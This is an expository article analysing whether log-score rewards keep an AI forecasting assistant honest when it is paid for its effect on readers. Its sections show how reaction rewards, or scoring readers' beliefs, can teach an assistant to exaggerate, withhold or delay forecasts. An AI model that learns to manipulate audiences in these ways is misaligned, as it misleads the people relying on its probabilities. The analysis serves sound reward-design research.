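# Do log-score rewards keep an AI forecasting assistant honest when it is paid for its effect on an audience?

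## Forecasts, scores and what an honest revision means

A forecasting assistant is an AI system that publishes probabilities for future events and revises them as news comes in. It might estimate the probability that a government will fall before December, or assign probabilities to possible values of next year's inflation rate. One natural way to train the assistant is to reward it for its effect on readers, measured by how much it raised the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Theorists have studied human experts rewarded in the same way, such as stock market analysts whose income depends on moving a market. In both cases, the worry is that a forecaster rewarded for changing minds may gain by withholding news, or by misleading people first and correcting them later.

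In an invented example, an assistant covers labour disputes. On Monday it publishes a 30% chance that dockworkers at a large port will strike before the end of the month. Its readers have no better source, so they adopt the same estimate. On Wednesday the assistant finds a notice in a local paper that the union has rented a hall for a strike vote, and its own estimate rises to 60%. It could publish 60% immediately, publish 45% now and 60% on Friday, stay silent until Friday, or publish 20% now so that the later correction looks more impressive. Which of these it learns to do depends on the reward.

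The audience belief is the probability that readers give to an outcome. Here it is 30% before the revision and, if readers accept the new figure, 60% after it. A face-value audience is one that adopts whatever the assistant publishes. A signal is new evidence about the outcome, either public or known only to the assistant. The notice about the hall is a signal that moves the assistant's estimate by 30 percentage points.

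### Scoring a single forecast

The log score of a forecast is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the strike takes place, the 60% forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 and the 30% forecast scores ln 0.3 = −1.20. Certainty in the right outcome scores 0, the maximum, and a probability of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity. (For a continuous quantity such as an inflation rate, the score uses the probability density at the outcome instead, and can rise above zero.) Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide to the scores on a large public forecasting platform, shows how lopsided the penalties are. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses an extra 2.3 if it does not.

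The log score's advantage is that it is proper, which means a forecaster's expected score is highest when it reports its true belief. A rule is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. If q is the forecaster's belief, p is its report, and S(p, q) is the score it expects from reporting p when it believes q, then propriety requires S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, reverse the inequality because they treat a score as a penalty; both conventions are in use. They trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the property in 1956.

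Some scores look sensible but don't make honesty the best strategy. Suppose a platform pays forecasters the probability they gave to the correct answer, and asks whether a fair die will show a six. The honest answer is about 17%. Metaculus computes that this answer earns 0.72 on average while an answer of 5% earns 0.80, so forecasters earn more by exaggerating. Under the log score, the honest answer does better, averaging −0.45 compared with −0.54 for 5%.

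Under the log score, a forecaster who believes q but reports p lowers its expected score by the sum over outcomes of q ln(q/p). This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when p and q are the same, so an honest report maximises the expected score. If the forecaster believes the strike has a 60% chance but reports 80%, its expected score falls by 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2), or about 0.10. The proof assumes that the forecaster maximises its expected score. One that cares only about finishing first in a small contest may do better by gambling.

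### Paying for the improvement

An assistant that revises its forecasts needs a reward for each revision. This can be the change in log score, which is the score after the revision minus the score before it. If the assistant raises the probability of a strike from 30% to 60% and the strike happens, it earns −0.51 − (−1.20) = 0.69. This is ln 2, because the revision doubled the probability given to the actual outcome. If there is no strike, the assistant loses 0.56, because it lowered the probability of that outcome from 70% to 40%. Subtracting the old score doesn't change the incentive for a single revision, since nothing the assistant does now can alter the old forecast. But it means the assistant can lose by making the current forecast worse.

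Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed a market based on this subtraction, described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007). Anyone can replace the current forecast at any time if they pay off the previous forecaster according to that person's score. Each new forecast therefore earns its own score minus the score of the forecast it replaces. Someone with nothing to add can repeat the current forecast and get exactly zero, while someone who disagrees expects to profit by changing it to match their own belief, at least on that one move.

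When the payments for a whole series are added up, the intermediate scores cancel:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s_T − s_{T−1}) = s_T − s₀

The sponsor pays for the distance between the first forecast and the last, however many steps or people it took to get there. That also caps the bill. If the sponsor starts the market at her own honest estimate, the most she should expect to pay under the log score is the entropy of that estimate, which for a starting forecast of 30% comes to 0.61. Hanson gives another reason to prefer the logarithm: among proper rules it alone pays according to nothing but the probability assigned to the event that occurred. (With only two outcomes this is no distinction, because one probability fixes the other.)

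Because of the cancellation, the crudest trick in the port example, publishing a false forecast and then correcting it, gains nothing by itself. Suppose the assistant publishes 20% on Wednesday and 60% on Friday, and the strike happens. The first move loses 0.41 and the second gains 1.10, for a total of 0.69, the same as for going straight to 60%. The false forecast could raise the total only if something happened in between, for instance if another forecaster or a public signal moved the readers on Thursday and the false 20% had changed how they responded.

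A myopic forecaster maximises only the reward for its current revision, and a proper score is enough to keep it honest. A non-myopic forecaster maximises the total reward over all its revisions, so it may accept a loss now to set up a larger gain later. Ban, Azar and Mansour (2017), in *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions*, stress that when a forecaster makes several predictions, a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only on the last one. However, they prove that in their own model the best strategy is always to revise honestly and immediately.

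### What the designer wants

A designer's first requirement is that revisions be truthful, meaning that each published number matches the assistant's belief at that moment. In the port example, only 60% meets this requirement. Publishing 45% moves readers in the right direction and would even earn the assistant something, but it misreports the assistant's belief.

A truthful forecast can still come too late. A revision is prompt if the assistant publishes it at the first permitted moment after a new signal. A shipping company that hears about the strike vote on Wednesday can reroute its cargo, but by Friday the ship may have sailed. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Yu, 2020) studies two cases, one in which information is worthless after a deadline and one in which its value decays steadily, and requires that a market make its participants report "truthfully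 and on time". It also cautions against seeking speed without limit, because forecasters racing to be first can spend more on gathering the information than it is worth to anyone.

The change in log score doesn't depend on when the forecast is made. If nobody else moves the readers in the meantime, the step from 30% to 60% earns the same on Friday as on Wednesday. Metaculus instead averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open, weighting each forecast by how long it stands and counting the time before the first one as zero. A forecaster who expects to score above zero therefore loses by waiting. An assistant rewarded under Hanson's rule has no such reason to hurry, apart from the risk that someone else will move the readers first.

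The designer's remaining aim is disclosure, meaning that the final forecast reflects every signal the assistant has received. An assistant could promptly publish 60%, then learn that the employer has broken off talks and never revise the forecast. Readers would go into the last week with an outdated number, even though each forecast was honest when the assistant issued it. The assistant need not publish the evidence itself, although readers may well want it.

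Whether traders disclose their information promptly as well as completely depends on how their signals relate. Signals are informational substitutes if each is worth less once the other is known, and complements if each is worth more. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates both with rain. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes because they provide much of the same information. Temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close together, which you can't tell from either number alone. In the markets the paper studies, traders whose signals are substitutes (in a strict sense) rush to reveal them, while traders with complements delay for as long as possible. Both groups eventually reveal their information, but traders with complements may do so after the decision it should have informed.

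### Two things that "audience impact" can mean

Ban and colleagues describe experts who want "maximum impact on an audience", but their model rewards only impact that moves the audience towards the truth. The reward is the logarithm of f₊(x₀)/f₋(x₀), where x₀ is the value that occurs, and f₋ and f₊ are the market's probability densities just before and just after the expert's prediction. This is an impact score, meaning the change in the log score of the audience's belief. If the port assistant publishes 60% but its cautious readers move only from 30% to 45%, and the strike happens, the impact score is ln(0.45/0.30) = 0.41, less than the 0.69 that the assistant's own forecast gained over the initial 30%.

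A reaction reward depends on how the audience responds, regardless of the outcome. The response might be the size or direction of a price move, the number of readers, or their approval. A developer can measure all of these the same afternoon but has to wait until the end of the month for an impact score, which is a big reason developers are tempted to use reactions instead.

The log score and the reaction reward soon favor different forecasts. The table below shows this for the invented port example, where the audience starts at 30% and takes the forecast at face value, while the assistant believes 60%. The reaction reward is one point for every percentage point by which the readers' estimate moves.

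| Published forecast | Impact score if strike | Impact score if no strike | Expected impact score | Reaction reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.41 | +0.13 | −0.19 | 10 |
| 45% | +0.41 | −0.24 | +0.15 | 15 |
| 60% | +0.69 | −0.56 | +0.19 | 30 |
| 80% | +0.98 | −1.25 | +0.09 | 50 |
| 99% | +1.19 | −4.25 | −0.98 | 69 |

The expected impact score is highest at the honest forecast of 60%, but the reaction reward keeps rising as the forecast becomes more extreme, because it doesn't depend on what happens at the port. Whether rewards based on the log score keep an assistant honest depends on this difference. A theorem at least gives a starting point for showing that an impact score rewards honesty, but each reaction reward added to it needs a separate argument.

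Both columns also rest on the assumption that the forecast doesn't affect the chance of a strike, which may be false. If the port's managers read "60%" and improve their offer, the forecast is performative, meaning that its publication changes the chance of the event it describes. The economist and columnist Tim Harford raises this as a general worry about AI prediction in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), where he writes that predictions are often an attempt to shape the future as well as to describe it.

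### How good AI forecasters are in 2026

All of this would matter little if people had no reason to believe the assistant. Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly better than AI. Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of contests between AI forecasting bots and a team of professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20.03 points and statistically significant.

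Metaculus compares forecasters by the difference in their log scores, multiplied by 100. On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 20 points therefore means that the professionals gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher, in relative terms and on geometric average. A gap of 0.26 points means a probability about a quarter of one per cent higher, such as 50.13% instead of 50%. A null result from one season does not prove equality, and the professionals still look stronger individually, since Wilson finds that four of the ten beat every individual bot. AI has done better in other contests. An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

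ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. On its index, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 50, and an infallible oracle scores 100. Harford reported in October that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had already found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters that summer. The institute cautions that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions.

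In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that offers human superforecasting to decision-makers, disputes how much the result means. It objects that many of the benchmark's questions have answers in sports databases and climate records, and that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the second objection is serious for an assistant paid by impact. A system that copies the market can look very accurate on a benchmark that scores each forecast by itself, but it would earn zero under Hanson's rule, where its forecast is scored against that same market price.

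Parity also holds only for ordinary questions about whether something will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Both humans and AI systems have also forecast AI progress poorly. This summer top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous prize problems in mathematics, within the year. AI did solve one, so the forecast's log score is ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

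People are using the forecasts anyway. Start-ups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen offer specialised AI forecasters, which Alexander contrasts with hiring a team of superforecasters, which costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. He expects AI policy and grantmaking to be among the early uses, if the systems can learn to forecast AI itself. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has already published probabilities from all three companies' systems. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) prints them next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, with the reasoning each system supplied.

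## Deciding whose belief to score, and against what

Start with an assistant that makes a single revision. The readers begin at probability m, the assistant believes p, and it publishes r, which the readers adopt as their own belief. If the event happens, the log score of the readers' belief changes by ln(r/m). If it doesn't, the score changes by ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)). The assistant gives these two cases probabilities p and 1 − p, so it expects to earn

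p ln(r/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)).

Because ln(r/m) equals ln(p/m) − ln(p/r), and likewise for the other term, this splits into

KL(p, m) − KL(p, r).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. For a yes-or-no question, KL(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). The assistant's report appears only in KL(p, r), which reaches its minimum of zero when r = p, so the assistant does best by reporting honestly.

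Suppose the readers are at 50% and the assistant believes 70%. An honest forecast earns 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.082 nats on average (the nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). Publishing 90% lowers that by KL(0.7, 0.9) = 0.154 to −0.071, which is worse than the zero it would get for saying nothing. A small exaggeration reduces the reward much less. Publishing 75% lowers it by only 0.006, and any forecast between 50% and about 86% still earns something on average, so a developer can't conclude from a positive average reward that the assistant is honest.

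For continuous quantities, Ban and colleagues derive the same result using normal distributions. Their formula has one term for moving the central estimate and another for changing the spread. An assistant that keeps its inflation forecast centred on 3% but has honest grounds to halve the variance can expect a reward of 0.097.

The developer also has to choose the baseline m. This choice leaves the best report unchanged, but it does affect what the developer pays for. Imagine that the developer uses last month's 50% as the baseline, although public news has since moved readers to 70%. An assistant that repeats 70% then expects to collect 0.082 for telling readers what they already believe. If the developer measures the readers' belief just before publication, the same forecast earns nothing. (With a series of revisions, the assistant's own earlier forecasts help to set m, which the next section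 takes up.)

### Scoring the published number or the readers' belief

If readers adopt the forecast as it stands, scoring the published number is the same as scoring the readers' belief. Most readers keep some of their earlier opinion, however, so the two designs reward different forecasts. If readers end up at a after seeing the forecast r, the expected impact score is KL(p, m) − KL(p, a). The assistant maximizes this score by publishing whatever number brings readers to p, which is p itself only if they take the forecast at face value.

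Suppose readers move halfway towards a forecast in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and 0.85 at 70%. Readers who start at 50% and see an honest forecast of 70% will move to about 60%. To bring them to 70%, the assistant has to publish a forecast with log-odds of 1.69, or about 84.5%. The table compares the rewards for an assistant that believes the probability is 70%.

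| Published forecast | Readers end at | Expected reward for the published number | Expected reward for the readers' belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60.4% | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| 84.5% | 70.0% | 0.016 | 0.082 |
| 90% | 75.0% | −0.071 | 0.076 |
| 99% | 90.9% | −0.695 | −0.092 |

A forecast of 90% loses the assistant money if the developer scores the published number, but earns more than an honest forecast if the developer scores the readers' resulting beliefs. More generally, if readers move a fraction w of the way from their starting belief to the published forecast, measured in log-odds, then scoring their beliefs gives the assistant the highest expected reward for publishing a forecast 1/w times as far from that starting belief as its own belief is.

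Exaggerating leaves readers with the right probability only if they all discount forecasts by the same amount. If half of them take forecasts at face value and the other half move only half way, the assistant maximises the average impact score by publishing about 73.7%. The trusting readers then end up at 73.7% and the sceptical ones at 62.6%, so nobody holds the assistant's actual belief of 70%. Readers may also learn to convert 84.5% back to 70%. If they then still move only half way towards the converted figure, the assistant has to publish 96.7% to bring them to 70%, and that number is useless to anyone who doesn't know how to convert it.

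The assistant's incentives also depend on how the developer polls the audience. Suppose half the readers adopt the forecast completely and half ignore it. If the developer scores each reader separately and averages the scores, the assistant still does best by being honest, because readers who ignore the forecast contribute zero whatever the forecast is. If the developer averages the readers' beliefs first and scores the average, the assistant does best by publishing 90%, since this puts the average at 70%. Scoring readers separately removes this incentive to exaggerate, but not when each reader moves only part of the way toward the forecast.

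Scoring readers' beliefs still has an advantage. If the assistant honestly reports 70% and readers end up believing 60%, some of its information is wasted, and only the impact score gives it a reason to explain its evidence well enough to be believed. But the assistant can close the gap just as well by exaggerating its forecast, which is easier than explaining it better. It is safer to base the reward on the published forecast and separately track how much readers discount it, as a measure of how well the assistant communicates.

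### How far people move

How much exaggeration the impact score rewards depends on how heavily readers discount forecasts. Psychologists usually measure this as the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. These figures cover advice in general, not only advice from AI.

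In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers. In each round they forecast a quantity, such as the number of applications to a grant programme, then saw a recommendation and gave a final forecast. The researchers had fixed the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from an official AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The fitted weight on the advice was 0.65 for the official AI and 0.55 for each of the others, with wide margins of error (0.42 to 0.79 for the official AI). The average share of the distance people moved from their first forecast towards the recommendation was lower, at 0.38 for the official AI, 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert. This is partly because the fitted weights are influenced more by rounds where the advice was far from the first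 forecast.

Liu and Sinchaisri also prove that an adviser who wants a reader's final estimate to hit a target must recommend a value beyond it. If the reader starts at μ and moves a share w of the way to the recommendation, the adviser should recommend μ + (target − μ)/w, which is the log-odds rule above applied to ordinary quantities. With a weight of 0.65, the recommendation is about 1.5 times as far from the reader's starting point as the target is, and with 0.38 it is about 2.6 times as far. A developer who doesn't know which weight is right can't predict how much an assistant trained on an impact score will learn to exaggerate.

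Readers can also ask another AI for a second opinion. When players saw both AI recommendations, they gave 0.37 of the weight to the official system, 0.28 to the personal assistant and 0.35 to their own first guess. In the theory, an adviser that can predict the other AI's answer shifts its own recommendation in the opposite direction to cancel that answer's effect. But if only some readers ask the other AI, no single recommendation brings everyone to the target. The researchers tried a simple version of this shift, and the average error fell from 30.3 to 24.9, although the result was compatible with no improvement. An assistant rewarded on readers' beliefs would therefore have a reason to misstate its forecast even to people who trust it completely, if they also trust another chatbot that disagrees with it.

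A single discount factor is a simplification. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of before-and-after probabilities from 377 Americans. Participants looked at a photograph and gave the probability that the person pictured was over 21. An AI then told them "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and they could revise their estimate. On average they moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's answer. They moved furthest when it contradicted a confident opinion, and hardly at all when they already leaned its way. After hearing "over 21", for example, people who already put the probability above about 62% stayed roughly where they were. The pattern was the same whether or not participants knew how accurate the AI was. This suggests that the discount varies with the reader's starting belief, but because the AI gave no probabilities,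 the result doesn't show how far people move towards a number.

How much weight people give an AI's advice also varies with who they are and what else they know. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which lay people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on it less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Kovach and colleagues cite similar findings for radiologists, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to diagnose fictional patients using a symptom and up to three opinions, each correct two-thirds of the time. Participants treated AI opinions as about as informative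 as human ones, but gave human opinions some extra weight for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In a second study, where the advisers differed in accuracy, people gave advice less weight than the statistics justified, and the preference for humans disappeared.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested deliberate distortion with something close to an assistant rewarded on its readers' log score. The researchers recorded how people changed their answers after seeing advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. (The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people.) Participants changed their answers on 35% to 56% of the questions, depending on the task. The researchers trained a model of this behaviour, then adjusted the displayed confidence to minimise the log loss (the log score with its sign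 reversed) of the person's final answer. This made the advice overconfident, but in a follow-up with British participants it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on paintings and 1.7 on recognising cities, compared with the unadjusted advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users, and they don't recommend it for practical use.

Exaggeration doesn't always help. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people made worse decisions both when the AI displayed too much confidence, because they followed bad advice, and when it displayed too little, because they ignored good advice.

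Sometimes an AI helps people most by understating its confidence. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw probabilities that matched the AI's accuracy, another saw more cautious ones, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. Novices tend to be overconfident, and only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to about 0.041. Rewarding this AI for readers' later calibration would therefore have trained it to understate its confidence, whereas the reward in Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiment led to overstatement.

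A developer who measures readers' beliefs should ask them for probabilities before and after the forecast, and pay them something for accuracy, rather than ask whether the forecast was persuasive. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more convincing than human ones, but the charitable donation decisions of people who received AI advice did not differ from those of people who received human advice or none.

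### Questions that resolve late or never

Some questions have no outcome available to score against. Nobody will observe how many jobs a city would have had without its new minimum wage, and the outcome of a forecast about 2060 will come too late to train a system this year. In such cases a developer might score the forecast against a later, better-informed belief instead.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, show how this could work. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report once each. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability. If the final forecast is z, a forecaster who moved the market from m to r receives

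z ln(r/m) + (1 − z) ln((1 − r)/(1 − m)).

A forecaster's reward is the change in log score from their report, averaged over the two possible outcomes using the final forecast's probabilities. Someone who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.167 if the final forecast is 80%. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too little new evidence arrives after them to judge their reports. Since the closing time is random, forecasters don't know when they report whether they will be in that group. With k = 5 and a 4% chance of closing after each report, a forecaster has about an 18% chance of receiving the flat fee.

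The formula rewards a forecaster for reporting the value it expects z to take. If it reports honestly and later forecasters use its report correctly, that value is its own belief, because if it expected z to differ, it should already have revised that belief. But a dishonest report can also move z. The reward is higher when the report and the final forecast agree on an extreme value than on a moderate one, so a forecaster may be tempted to exaggerate to make later forecasts more extreme.

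Srinivasan and colleagues address this by making sure enough independent evidence arrives afterwards. They assume that signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the outcome is known, seeing one forecaster's evidence doesn't help predict another's. This assumption would fail if several forecasters had read the same news story, or were copies of the same language model working from the same search results. Under this and some more technical assumptions, the influence of a false report shrinks exponentially as new signals come in. With enough new signals, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. In the simplest case, where each forecaster has a single yes-or-no clue that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula requires k to be at least six. The required number rises when clues are weaker, or when a forecaster's possible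 signals are so similar that it could easily pass one off as another.

The guarantee fails if later forecasters just echo the assistant. In the paper's example, the market stands at 50%, and the first forecaster's evidence can lead it to believe only 49% or 99%. It believes 49%, and the next forecaster knows almost nothing. If the first forecaster reports 49%, the final forecast stays near 49% and the first forecaster earns roughly zero. If it reports 99%, the next forecaster believes it and repeats it, and the first forecaster earns about 0.64. If the developer scored the same lie against the real outcome instead, the first forecaster would expect to lose 1.66.

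With a perfect echo, z equals r and the reward becomes KL(r, m). An assistant that moves readers from 50% to 70% earns 0.082, while one that moves them to either 99% or 1% earns 0.64. The reward now depends on how far readers move, regardless of the truth, which makes it a kind of reaction reward, covered in a later section. If everyone repeats the existing market forecast instead, they all earn zero. An audience that gets most of its information from the assistant is therefore a poor substitute for the outcome, however long the developer waits before polling it.

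A developer could instead score the assistant against forecasters who never see its number. The assistant then can't mislead them, but it has an incentive to hedge towards what everyone believed at the start. Suppose the starting forecast is 50%, the assistant believes 70%, and the only forecaster it is scored against has one independent clue that is right 70% of the time. The assistant should expect that forecaster to report about 53% on average, so it does best by publishing 53%. The incentive fades as the forecasters who don't see its number gather more evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer a single market, because splitting the forecasters in two leaves each group with only half the information. They did not test either design, and they note that earlier experiments with paying people according to each other's answers had mixed results.

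## Paying for a series of revisions: when honesty at once is the best strategy

If only the assistant changes readers' forecasts, the intermediate scores cancel, as they did in the port example. Suppose readers start at 50%, and the assistant publishes 70% in March and 90% in April. It earns a total of 0.59 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. It would earn the same total if it published 20% in March instead.

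The cancellation that limits the total payment in Hanson's market also weakens the incentive to be honest. A proper score makes honesty strictly best for the last forecast, but the assistant loses nothing by giving any March forecast other than 0% or 100%, or by staying quiet until April. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) defines promptness as a strict preference for speaking early, so an assistant that is indifferent about when it speaks fails the definition. If the developer adds even a tiny payment for dramatic changes, the path through 20% pays more than honesty at once.

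### How public news breaks the tie

Readers usually learn more from other sources between forecasts. If the developer uses the assistant's first forecast as the baseline for the second, the terms cancel as before. If the developer instead measures readers' belief again just before the second forecast, what the assistant said in March affects its total pay.

Suppose readers start at 50% and the assistant believes 70%. After the first forecast, readers see a public clue that points the right way 70% of the time, whether or not the event happens. Given the outcome, the clue is independent of the assistant's evidence. The assistant then publishes an honest second forecast that combines the clue with what it already knew. This forecast is 84% or 50%, depending on the clue. The table shows the expected improvement in readers' log score from each stage, given the assistant's evidence.

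| First forecast | Gain from first forecast | Gain from public clue | Gain from second forecast | Assistant's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (honest) | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0 | 0.082 |
| None (readers stay at 50%) | 0 | 0.082 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| 90% | −0.071 | 0.083 | 0.140 | 0.068 |
| 20% | −0.500 | 0.151 | 0.501 | 0.001 |

The three gains add up to about 0.152 in every row, because readers always end at the same honest forecast. The first forecast only changes how much of that improvement comes from the clue, and the assistant isn't paid for that part. If the assistant publishes 20%, the clue corrects part of the error before the assistant can. If it stays silent, readers learn from the clue some of what the assistant could have told them first. The clue improves readers' forecast least when they already hold the honest 70%, because they are then best at predicting the clue itself. They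 give it a 58% chance of pointing towards the event, which is correct given the assistant's evidence.

Ban proves a general version of this for a forecaster who speaks before and after a rival. The first forecast can't change the sum of their rewards, so the forecaster does best by choosing the first forecast that leaves the rival the least to earn. Whether that forecast is honest depends on how the two sets of evidence are related. Ban and colleagues show that honesty is the best strategy in a model where both the expert and the public keep learning until the outcome is known.

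### An expert who keeps learning

The expert in their model forecasts a number, such as the price of a commodity on its delivery date. With t periods left, the public's estimate differs from the outcome by the sum of t independent random steps, each normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. Public news reveals one step per period, so the variance of the public's error falls from t to t − 1, and so on down to zero. The public's estimate is therefore a random walk that ends at the outcome.

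The expert is ahead of the public by a fixed proportion. Each step is the sum of two independent parts, one with variance q that the expert already knows and one with variance 1 − q that it doesn't, where q is the expert's quality. The variance of the expert's error is (1 − q)t, so an expert with q = 0 knows only what the public knows, and one with q = 1 knows the outcome. Ban (2017), in *Truthfulness in Repeated Predictions*, suggests that this might happen because many hidden factors determine the outcome and the expert has already discovered some of them.

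Our running example is a commodity due for delivery in ten weeks. The public expects a price of $100, with a variance of 10 (a standard deviation of about $3.16). An assistant with q = 0.6, the value Ban and colleagues use to illustrate a typical expert, expects $104, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of $2). Its reward for each forecast is the impact score, which is based on the density readers give to the eventual price. If the assistant publishes $104, its expected reward is 0.96.

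Readers in the model have good reason to take the expert's report at face value. The public's estimate is the expert's estimate plus noise that is unrelated to the expert's remaining errors. Once readers know that the expert says $104, their old figure of $100 adds no information about the price. They therefore adopt $104 and, because they know q, the variance of 4 as well.

Suppose the assistant then says nothing for five weeks. Readers combine its old forecast with the public news that has arrived since. If the expert forecast y_T with T periods left, and the public's own estimate was x_T then and is x_t now, readers' new estimate is

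[x_t/t + y_T/((1 − q)T) − x_T/T] ÷ [1/t + q/((1 − q)T)].

Each estimate's weight is one over its variance, so more precise estimates count for more. The formula subtracts the old public estimate because the other two already include the evidence behind it, which readers would otherwise count twice. The variance of the readers' new belief is one over the second bracket. In the example, that variance is 2.86, and the forecast from five weeks ago still has a weight of 5/7.

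### Why a lie costs more than it returns

Under the log score, shifting a normal forecast by c lowers its expected reward by c²/(2V), where V is the variance of the published forecast. If the assistant publishes $106 when it believes $104, c is 2 and V is 4, so the lie lowers its expected reward by 0.50, from 0.96 to 0.46.

When the assistant returns five weeks later with an honest forecast, readers are still further from the truth than they would have been without the lie, but the error has shrunk. The old forecast now has a weight of 5/7, so the $2 lie leaves readers' estimate only $1.43 too high. In general, the remaining error is c·v/V, where v is the variance of readers' belief just before the second forecast. Correcting it adds c²v/(2V²) to the expected reward, which is 0.36 in the example. The lie lowered the expected reward by 0.50, so the net loss is 0.14.

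News during those five weeks could also move readers closer to the assistant or further away, changing what the correction earns. This makes no difference on average, because the assistant can't predict which way the news will move readers who have heard an honest forecast. If it could, it should already have changed its own forecast.

The assistant recovers a fraction v/V of what it loses by telling the lie. Public news can only reduce readers' uncertainty in this model, so v is always smaller than V and the assistant always loses overall. A series of lies doesn't help either. Readers forget each forecast after the next one, so each lie affects only two payments, and the same calculation applies to every pair of consecutive forecasts. Honesty and trust are therefore an equilibrium, because the assistant can't gain by lying to readers who believe it, and readers are right to believe an honest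 assistant.

The net loss depends on how much readers learn from other sources before the next forecast. In the example, V/v equals (1 − q)T/t + q. The table below shows the net loss, calculated from this ratio, when the first forecast is shifted by one standard deviation. The initial loss from that shift is always 0.50.

| Next forecast | q = 0.2 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 week | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
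| After 5 weeks | 0.222 | 0.143 | 0.024 |
| After 9 weeks | 0.439 | 0.391 | 0.155 |

People would most like to build an assistant that knows nearly everything and revises every week, but that kind of assistant has the least incentive to be honest along the way. Readers trust it so much that public news hardly moves them, so the assistant gets to correct almost all of its own lie. This is close to the starting case, where nobody else moved readers at all. The theorem still holds at q = 0.95, but the penalty of 0.003 is tiny compared with the luck in any single outcome, so training is unlikely to pick it up reliably.

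### Why speaking at once wins

Honest forecasts could still come late. Ban and colleagues rule this out by working backwards from the last permitted date. On that date, an honest forecast has an expected reward of at least zero and silence earns zero, so the expert speaks. For each earlier date, they assume the expert will speak on every later date and ask whether it should speak on this one too.

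If the expert hasn't spoken before, the expected gain from forecasting now as well as next time is

½ [s·d²/t − qs − ln(1 − qs)],

where d is its disagreement with the public, t is the number of periods left, and s is the share of the remaining time that would pass before the next permitted date. The first term is never negative. The other two together can't be negative either, because −ln(1 − z) is always at least z.

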